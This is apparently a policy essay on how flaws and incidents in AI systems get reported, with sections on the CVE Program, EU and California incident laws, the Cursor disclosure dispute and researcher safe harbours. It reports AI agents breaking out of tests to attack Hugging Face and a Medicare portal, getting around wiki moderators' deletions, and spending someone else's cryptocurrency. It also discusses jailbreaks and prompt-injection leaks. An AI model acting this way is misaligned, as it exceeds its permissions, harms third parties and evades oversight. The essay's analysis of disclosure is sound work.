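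In its August account, OpenAI doesn't cite any legal duty as its reason for telling Hugging Face or the public. California sued the company on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, so the complaint is chiefly about OpenAI's failure to prevent it.

### An email about a "security vulnerability"

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal came earlier, on 19 June, but took much longer to become known. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into the portal, which is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released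 to parliament.

OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and spent the next few days confirming that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

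The heading was accurate, since the portal did have a weakness that Services Australia had to repair. OpenAI also disclosed that its model had read program files and created a small test file on the server. But the email reads much like a researcher's bug report, with a model that "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". Services Australia's staff followed the usual steps for such a report, first checking whether the bug existed. A message to senior officials that OpenAI's agent had broken into a government system would probably have travelled faster.

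Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). The delay before the email was 83 days. For up to 54 of them, OpenAI may not have known about the breach, which is a failure of monitoring. The last 29 days are harder to excuse, because the company knew and the portal was still open to anyone who found the same weakness. The government was responsible for some of the later delay.

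It isn't clear that anyone had a legal duty to report the breach. Australia's data breach notification rules apply to personal information and put the duty on the organisation that holds it. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed. The law firm Sparke Helmore has considered how Australia's existing criminal and privacy laws might apply to break-ins by AI. The government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

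### What OpenAI publishes voluntarily

OpenAI's agents had also taken over part of DseWiki, a nearly dormant German wiki about programming. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers found agents had made more than 15,000 edits over about two months, sharing tips on cheating and hacking. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way around the deletions.

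OpenAI knew about its agents' wiki messages for weeks and didn't tell the public. It later explained that the misalignment was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. TechRadar reports that OpenAI also said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a traditional security incident. OpenAI had a familiar model to follow for the Hugging Face attack, in which agents stole credentials and ran code on a victim's servers. The wiki messages looked more like spam than a break-in, because anyone may edit a wiki, but they were arguably as informative as the attack about how the models behave.

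In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with its first six reports. The framework is voluntary and, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. An event can therefore qualify without an attacker or any measurable harm.

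The list had grown to 19 cases by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two that resemble the test report about an agent. In one, which OpenAI marked "critical", a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In the other, a model used someone else's cryptocurrency wallet to make a payment, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the June payment in September.

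Few companies publish such embarrassing detail, and OpenAI deserves some credit for it. But it decides which cases to include and when to publish them. It didn't name the government whose website the agent entered, so readers can't check whether that government received a proper warning.

Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute identified 19 events in one of its own evaluations, where it had authorised agents to attack only simulated networks. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest another company's, as OpenAI reports. When an outside body runs the test, it is even less clear whether the evaluator or the developer should report what the agent did.

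### What the law requires companies to report

Three recent laws replace some of this discretion with deadlines. Each has a different trigger.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" without mentioning attackers. The term covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

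Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI's governance framework is written to satisfy, adds deadlines of two to 15 days. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company.

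California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
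- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

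The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report an "actively exploited vulnerability", which is one where there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents affecting the product's security, such as one that could put malicious code on customers' machines.

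| Law | Who reports | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
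| SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | 24 hours, with more detail within 72 hours | A national computer security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

The Cyber Resilience Act sets the shortest reporting deadline because other customers may be under attack through the same weakness. The duty to report applies to a library that runs hostile code, or an assistant that can be made to leak files by email, if criminals have used the weakness and the Act covers the product. A researcher's demonstration wouldn't trigger the duty. A jailbreak most likely wouldn't either, and if somebody used one to cause serious harm, the relevant rules would be in the AI laws.

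Article 73 is the first rule discussed here that could require a company to report the biased screening model. The AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, and discrimination can breach EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An employer that identifies such an incident must tell the provider and the authorities. But EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring until December 2027. The duty also does little to help an applicant if neither the employer nor the provider compares the scores of different groups.

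### The laws applied to the agents

The Hugging Face attack fits SB 53 poorly. No one appears to have died or been injured, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests damage near $1 billion, so only the clause on deception might apply. The agents did subvert OpenAI's controls, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than disloyalty to the developer. But exploiting a weakness in a program isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, and lawyers could argue at length about whether the attack showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

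The EU code fits better because it has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, so if the code applied, a first report would have been due by 25 July. The German wiki incident is much harder to classify, and TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that it fits none of the EU categories cleanly. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers a broader range of incidents than the law does.

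Agents exploited vulnerabilities in JFrog's program two months before the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began. If this happened today, JFrog would have to decide whether an agent trying to pass a test is a "malicious actor" under the Act. The agents that entered Hugging Face did so without the owner's permission, but neither OpenAI nor anyone else had wanted them there. Reporting would still be sensible, since criminals could use the same weakness.

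Under all these laws, the company usually decides first whether an incident must be reported. Under OpenAI's governance framework, staff investigate a potential safety incident and then determine whether it meets the legal criteria for outside reporting. The CVE Program's rules give suppliers a similar right to decide first. The public can't easily check these decisions, because EU reports go to the authorities and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. California is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

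None of the laws requires a developer to warn an organisation whose systems its agent has broken into. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, since it requires a manufacturer to inform affected users of its own product, but Services Australia wasn't using an OpenAI product when the agent broke in. A developer could therefore meet every deadline in the table without telling the victim, whose system might remain vulnerable.

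### Is testing before release exempt?

The EU duties may not apply to these events. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exclusion covers the companies' tests.

They have a good case under the Act's wording. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On this reading, the agents' escape was a failed experiment, and the AI Office could not demand an incident report. Laws against hacking would still apply, because Article 2(8) requires research to comply with other EU law.

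The opposite reading relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which says that testing in real-world conditions is not excluded. Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world. But the Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had intended a simulation. Supporters of this reading have to argue that a test becomes a real-world test when the agents escape the simulation, whatever the developer planned.

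A better argument concerns the second model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered some of the agents. OpenAI was already selling a version of it with more safeguards, so it is awkward to call this a pre-release test. OpenAI could answer that the version it tested was never on the market.

Both sides can also cite recital 97 of the Act's preamble. It excludes models used only for research before release and states that model obligations shouldn't apply to some purely internal uses, but it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". OpenAI's governance framework covers some internal deployments where a model might circumvent oversight, so the company already accepts that keeping a model in-house doesn't remove every concern.

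On the text alone, the case for the exemption looks stronger for the internal model than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption is hard to defend as policy, because a developer could keep its most capable model in-house indefinitely and never have to report what the model did to other people's computers. The European Commission doesn't seem to think the exemption settles the matter. It has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies.

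## Who has to fix what, and what nobody fixes

A company can report an incident to a regulator on time and still not fix the cause. Whether anyone fixes it depends partly on how the original report was classified, because the classification affects who receives the report and what reasons they have to act on it.

### What each label sets in motion

A CVE ID mainly puts pressure on customers. The CVE Program can't order a supplier to write a fix, but a public record can set off scanner alerts and customers' patching deadlines. Other agencies also act on new records quickly. VulnCheck published *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), a record for a bug in a programming tool, on 17 July, and CISA added an assessment within an hour. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, listed the bug the same day in *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), and neither agency needed anything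 from the tool's maker.

A safety report may lead a developer to retrain a model or change a filter, but outsiders usually have to repeat the attack to find out whether anything changed. A CERT/CC note warns the public and names the suppliers, who are free to ignore it. An entry in ATLAS or AVID doesn't oblige anyone to act, but it helps readers who find it and have a product to protect.

The table below applies these channels to the five test reports. "Accepted" means written rules or past decisions favour taking the report, and "refused" means they favour turning it away. "Disputed" means they point both ways or differ between companies. The last row covers duties under these institutions' rules, customers' own patching rules and the incident laws.

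| | Hostile model file | Email that leaks files | Prompt that defeats several guardrails | Biased screening model | Agent that enters another system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE Program | Accepted | Accepted | Disputed | Refused | Disputed |
| CERT/CC | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Refused | Disputed |
| MITRE ATLAS | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Refused | Disputed |
| AVID | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Disputed | Accepted |
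| Company security channels | Accepted | Disputed | Refused | Refused | Disputed |
| Company safety channels | Refused | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Incident regulators | Refused until attackers use it | Accepted if attackers used it and the law covers the product | Refused unless it causes serious harm | Refused until December 2027 | Disputed |
| Who must act | Customers with patching rules; in the EU, the manufacturer once attackers use it | In the EU, the manufacturer, on the same condition | No one | No one yet; in the EU, the provider from December 2027 | No one clearly |

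The email attack is "disputed" only because the companies disagree about which channel should take it. If a researcher merely demonstrates the attack, the supplier has no clear duty to act, but it will often fix the product anyway because the victims would be its own customers.

### Three reports that nobody has to act on

The jailbreak can be reported to CERT/CC, ATLAS or AVID, but none of them can change a company's model. The companies that can change the models mostly exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties. No customer complains either, because the user who typed the prompt got the answer they wanted.

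A government can still step in. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut down access to them. Masnick (2026), who criticized the decision on the blog Techdirt, reports that a jailbreak prompted the controls and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told the government about it. According to Poireault (2026), the controls effectively banned anyone who wasn't a US national from using the models. This response was far harsher than anything a CVE Record would have led to, and it didn't come through any of the channels in the table. A developer that treats a jailbreak as a minor content complaint may therefore be underestimating its own risk.

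The screening model has no attacker, and the EU's reporting duty for hiring systems hasn't begun. Discrimination law may already make the employer liable, but to show discrimination an applicant would first need other applicants' scores, which only the employer and perhaps the vendor have.

The organisation the agent broke into will repair its own system, whoever was to blame. The developer's obligations are much less clear. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and nobody intended this one. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "new kind of security incident", according to FindLaw, but that description didn't create a duty to warn the victim. An EU regulator might be entitled to a report if the research exemption doesn't apply.

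### One flaw, many suppliers

The best evidence about weaknesses that several companies must fix separately comes from two attacks that Nicholas Boucher, Ross Anderson and colleagues developed at the University of Cambridge. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes invisible characters that control whether text runs left to right or right to left. The Trojan Source attack hid these characters in computer code so that a reviewer saw a different program from the one the computer would run. It worked on a dozen programming languages. A related attack, Bad Characters, used invisible and look-alike characters to fool systems that process language, and could hide hate speech from a filter or spoil a translation.

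The researchers spent 99 days coordinating the disclosure of Trojan Source. Their summary, *Talking Trojan* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2022), says that different suppliers wanted reports through a web form, a bounty platform, email or an encrypted mailing list. Many of the recipients were CNAs, but none would issue a CVE ID. MITRE issued two for the Unicode standard itself on the day the researchers asked, apparently without taking a view on whether the problem was a vulnerability. Boucher recalls in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024) that suppliers were noticeably more attentive once the messages included an ID.

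Developers of three code-hosting sites, four code editors and several programming languages released fixes. But the attack could be blocked in either the language or the editor, so language and editor developers could each leave the job to the other. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug" and argued that code review tools should catch such tricks. Julia's developers hadn't received the private warning, but added a defence to the language after publication.

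The Bad Characters researchers wrote to contacts at the affected companies and suggested defences. More than two years later, almost nothing had changed. Boucher gives several reasons, including the cost of retraining, data scientists' lack of practice at shipping urgent fixes, and security and language teams each expecting the other to act, even within the same company.

The comparison suggests that suppliers repair models less readily than code, but the Bad Characters reports also had no CVE ID, no coordinator and much less press coverage. Some of the companies might have responded if the researchers had used the methods they used for Trojan Source. That case does weaken one argument against giving a shared jailbreak an ID, because the two Unicode IDs were useful even though they weren't tied to one faulty product. But language models have no equivalent of Unicode's standards organisation,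 which set up a working group to address the attack and can change the standard itself.

Bounties make coordination harder. As far as Boucher's team could tell, a report sent through CERT/CC didn't qualify for any major company's bounty. A finder who wants the money will send separate reports to the companies that pay, and the others may never hear of the problem. This matters more for the email attack, which can earn a finder thousands of dollars, than for jailbreaks, where a finder who isn't in a private programme usually gives up little by going to CERT/CC.

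Competitors may also worry that exchanging warnings could breach antitrust law. An amendment proposed in June in the U.S. House (2026) would protect companies that share information in good faith about an AI "security risk". A company that wanted to share a warning about a biased model would need legal advice on whether bias counts as a security risk.

### Repairs that nobody can see

Google was the exception among the companies that received the Bad Characters report. Boucher, who reported the flaw, writes that Google "appears to have deployed an update" to Google Translate that resists invisible and look-alike characters, but not characters that reverse the direction of text.

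When a company repairs its own servers, customers have nothing to install, but they may still need to check whether the flaw affected them. If an assistant leaked files for three months before the repair, a business that used it needs to know which three months, so that it can search its records and warn the people whose files leaked. A CVE Record could provide those dates, since it can identify a hosted service by date. OpenAI generally does not assign CVE IDs to flaws on its servers, so ChatGPT customers usually have no such record to consult.

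Secrecy also makes it hard to notice when a flaw returns. A developer may replace its model several times a year, and a filter that worked with the old model may not work with the new one. Outsiders who never learned about the original flaw have no reason to test for it.

### Models that people have already downloaded

People download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, so the developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the old one. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) compares models that nobody repairs to old versions of Windows. The British health service was still running Windows XP in 2017, when the WannaCry attack hit it particularly hard.

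The Windows comparison works for the hostile model file, because the computer's owner wants to be protected and will probably install a corrected library. It doesn't work for a jailbreak, because the person running the model wants the forbidden answer and will keep the old version. They may not need a jailbreak at all, since people can alter the weights to remove a model's refusals. AI Law Wiki (2026) describes a closed demonstration in which members of the US House tried models altered this way. Once the weights are public, reporting another jailbreak protects almost nobody, though it may help the developer train the next model.

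Fixing a model can also make it less accurate. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to make an image classifier resist doctored pictures. The winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and the attacks still succeeded more than half the time. A company that had downloaded the original might sensibly decline that update. Lohn and Hoffman conclude that anyone who finds a flaw should inform the people who run the model as well as its developer. By contrast, they noted in 2022 that the British government didn't disclose flaws in software it considered "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one of many would achieve nothing. If officials applied that policy to language models, users could remain unaware of a large class of risks.

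### Developer and deployer

A hiring product might involve a developer that trained the model, a vendor that built the screening tool and an employer that chose the cut-off score. If the product treats applicants unfairly, each could honestly say that someone else's decision caused it. The developer never tested the model on job applications, the vendor didn't train it, and the employer can't inspect it.

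The companies nearest to the applicant are the least prepared for a report. Piao and colleagues found that model providers were the most likely to mention AI vulnerabilities in their disclosure policies, while many makers of AI applications had only generic documents. Large companies also pass responsibility to each other. OpenAI left Microsoft to deal with the login-token flaw that Lumia found, and Microsoft didn't think the flaw merited a CVE ID.

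The practical approach is usually to assign each fix to whoever can make it. The developer can make the model harder to fool, and the deployer can decide what a fooled model can reach. Requesting the two changes separately makes it harder for either party to pass the report to the other. But to do that, the finder has to know how the product is built, and few outsiders do.

### What NIST stopped analysing

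Since 15 April 2026, NIST has marked most new records outside its priorities as "Lowest Priority". It has also moved the unanalysed records from before March to "Not Scheduled". Critical software is one of NIST's priorities, and The Hacker News' *NIST Limits CVE Enrichment* (2026) reports that NIST takes its definition from a presidential order. A flaw in a start-up's email assistant could fall outside all the priorities until somebody uses it to attack the start-up's customers.

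NIST will no longer routinely calculate its own severity score if the CNA has provided one. This saves effort, but for many products the CNA is the supplier, so customers lose a second opinion. Varonis considered a flaw in Copilot critical and Microsoft considered it medium, so a customer with only Microsoft's score would have given it a lower priority. Anyone can email NIST to request an analysis or a separate score, but NIST promises to do the work only as resources allow.

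### Seven months with Cursor

A report can also stall when the flaw is ordinary and the finder knows where to send it. Cursor is a popular programming tool with a built-in AI assistant. On 15 December 2025, the security company Mindgard found that the Windows version would run a stranger's program without the user's permission. When a user opened a project, Cursor searched several places, including the project's folder, for Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code. If the folder contained a file called git.exe, Cursor ran it. Mindgard demonstrated this by renaming the Windows calculator git.exe and putting it in a project's folder. Calculator windows kept appearing for as long as the project stayed open.

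Much like the hostile model file, the attack lets a stranger take control of the computer when the user opens something from them, and it doesn't involve the language model.

According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, Mindgard reported the bug to Cursor on the day it found it and had to chase a reply. Cursor's security chief eventually explained that an automated process had failed and invited Mindgard into a private bounty programme on HackerOne. The programme closed the report as out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the bug and passed the details to Cursor. Mindgard says its later messages went unanswered, and it published everything on 14 July 2026, 211 days after the first report.

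Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) defends the company's original decision. Under Cursor's "shared responsibility model", customers choose which projects, prompts and outside content to bring into the tool, and problems that require something malicious to be there already are generally out of scope. Cursor also says the bug affected only Windows users who opened a folder containing a file with that exact name. Customers who worked with risky projects could turn on Workspace Trust, which restricts what an untrusted folder can do. Cursor accepts that it should have replied to Mindgard sooner.

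Mindgard has a commercial interest in the story because it sells security testing for AI products. Its post is also careless in places, giving the number of Cursor releases in the meantime as both "more than 70" and "197+". But HackerOne reproduced the bug, and Cursor doesn't deny it.

Cursor's argument about responsibility is weak for this bug because programmers routinely open other people's projects and don't expect that to run a hidden program. Cursor had also fixed a different bug involving malicious projects in February, after the company Novee reported it, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* (2026). The "shared responsibility" rule makes more sense for AI inputs, where a supplier can't guarantee that a model will ignore hostile text. Here Cursor used the same rule to exclude a bug it could fix by changing where its editor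 looked for a file.

By August, Cursor had stopped searching the open folder for Git, and it told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. The exact date of the fix is uncertain. A customer quoted press reports in which Cursor said it had dealt with the problem on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. But It's FOSS repeats a spokesperson's statement that the company was still "addressing this". The timing suggests that publicity, or the prospect of it, had some effect.

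The customer's post, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, describes the effects of the missing information. Their security team had stopped people using Cursor and wouldn't accept news articles as proof of a fix. The customer's tests suggested that the bug was gone, but Cursor's statement at the time mentioned only Workspace Trust. Cursor later confirmed that it had changed the code and said the complaint about its communication was fair.

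VulnCheck issued the CVE Record three days after publication, but it was an imperfect substitute for an advisory. As updated on 28 July, the record's machine-readable product list contains only version 3.2.16, while another field marks every unlisted version as affected. A scanner could miss most of the vulnerable versions or flag the repaired ones too, depending on which field it uses, and only Cursor had the information to correct the fields.

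### Legal protection for people who test

Mindgard could at least describe its work as security research, which has some legal protection in the United States. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone testing whether a model discriminates, for example, isn't obviously looking for a security flaw.

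Copyright law raises a similar question because it bans getting around technical locks on software. In 2024, US officials refused to create an exemption for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy, but explained that some common methods don't break this law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists jailbreak prompts, prompt injection, getting around limits on the number of requests, and opening a new account after a ban. Other laws may still apply, and a tester who breaks encryption to study bias probably remains at risk. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives researchers another chance to ask for an exemption.

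Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the head of the Copyright Office attributed the harm researchers complained of to companies' control of their platforms rather than to the copyright rule. That seems right, since a company that can close a researcher's account doesn't need to sue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for protection. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers without connections at the large companies feared losing their accounts, which had happened to some, and worried about their chances of getting a job there.

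In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a voluntary "safe harbor" for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to waive some restrictive terms, and to support researchers if someone else sues them (HackerOne, 2026). It explicitly aims to cover tests that don't fit ordinary vulnerability disclosure, so it could protect someone who studies bias or jailbreaks. But it applies only to systems that the company owns or controls. Even if the vendor of a screening tool welcomes an audit, the developer of the underlying model could still close the auditor's account.

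*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protection from both lawsuits and account suspensions for researchers who follow responsible disclosure practices and don't misuse sensitive data. It notes that developers could promise this in their own terms without waiting for a law. That would be the quickest improvement, because it deals with the threat researchers are most likely to face.

State legislatures haven't filled the gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the group Disclose.io, reviewed ten bills on advanced AI, four of which have become law. None of the ten makes researchers liable for anything, and none contains a safe harbour for those who use AI models in authorised security tests. Disclose.io expects an indirect effect, though it acknowledges this is an inference, because developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks may refuse more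 requests that look like hacking, including legitimate ones. It prefers Connecticut's law, which defines a cyberattack as access without permission and so excludes authorised tests.

### One intake or several

Two bills in Congress would give finders a common place to report. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have NIST run a voluntary programme and a national database for "vulnerabilities, failures, and other flaws". The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* covers both security and safety incidents. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, says the Senate bill would also give CISA 180 days to update the CVE Program for AI and would create a public, anonymised incident database within a year.

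A shared intake would help most when a report goes to the wrong people. A national desk might have recognised at once that OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal was reporting a break-in. Trojan Source found that using CERT/CC meant sending one report, answering questions in one place and getting help from its staff. A shared database could also record the biased screening model and the agent's break-in without anyone first having to decide whether they are security problems.

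Specialists still have good reason to keep their own channels, because an engineer who can confirm a memory bug in ten minutes may not know how to judge a hiring model. NIST's backlog shows that a single public body can fall behind when it promises to analyse everything. A public body would also have to protect its records of unrepaired flaws, whereas the common form FLARE-AI avoids that risk by keeping no copies.

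The sensible compromise is to have one place to submit reports and several groups to handle them. Senator Warner's office proposed something close to this in 2024, in an earlier bill to use existing procedures where possible and develop alternatives where they didn't fit. FLARE-AI already routes reports in software, so a public body wouldn't have to start from nothing.

Better routing would not have helped Mindgard, however. Its report reached the right company, HackerOne confirmed the bug, and Cursor still left it unfixed for months. Voluntary programmes can't compel a company to answer, but they could require participating companies to give a reason when they close a report and to let that reason be published in the database after a fixed period. This would help most with reports of jailbreaks and biased models, which companies now turn away without leaving any public trace.
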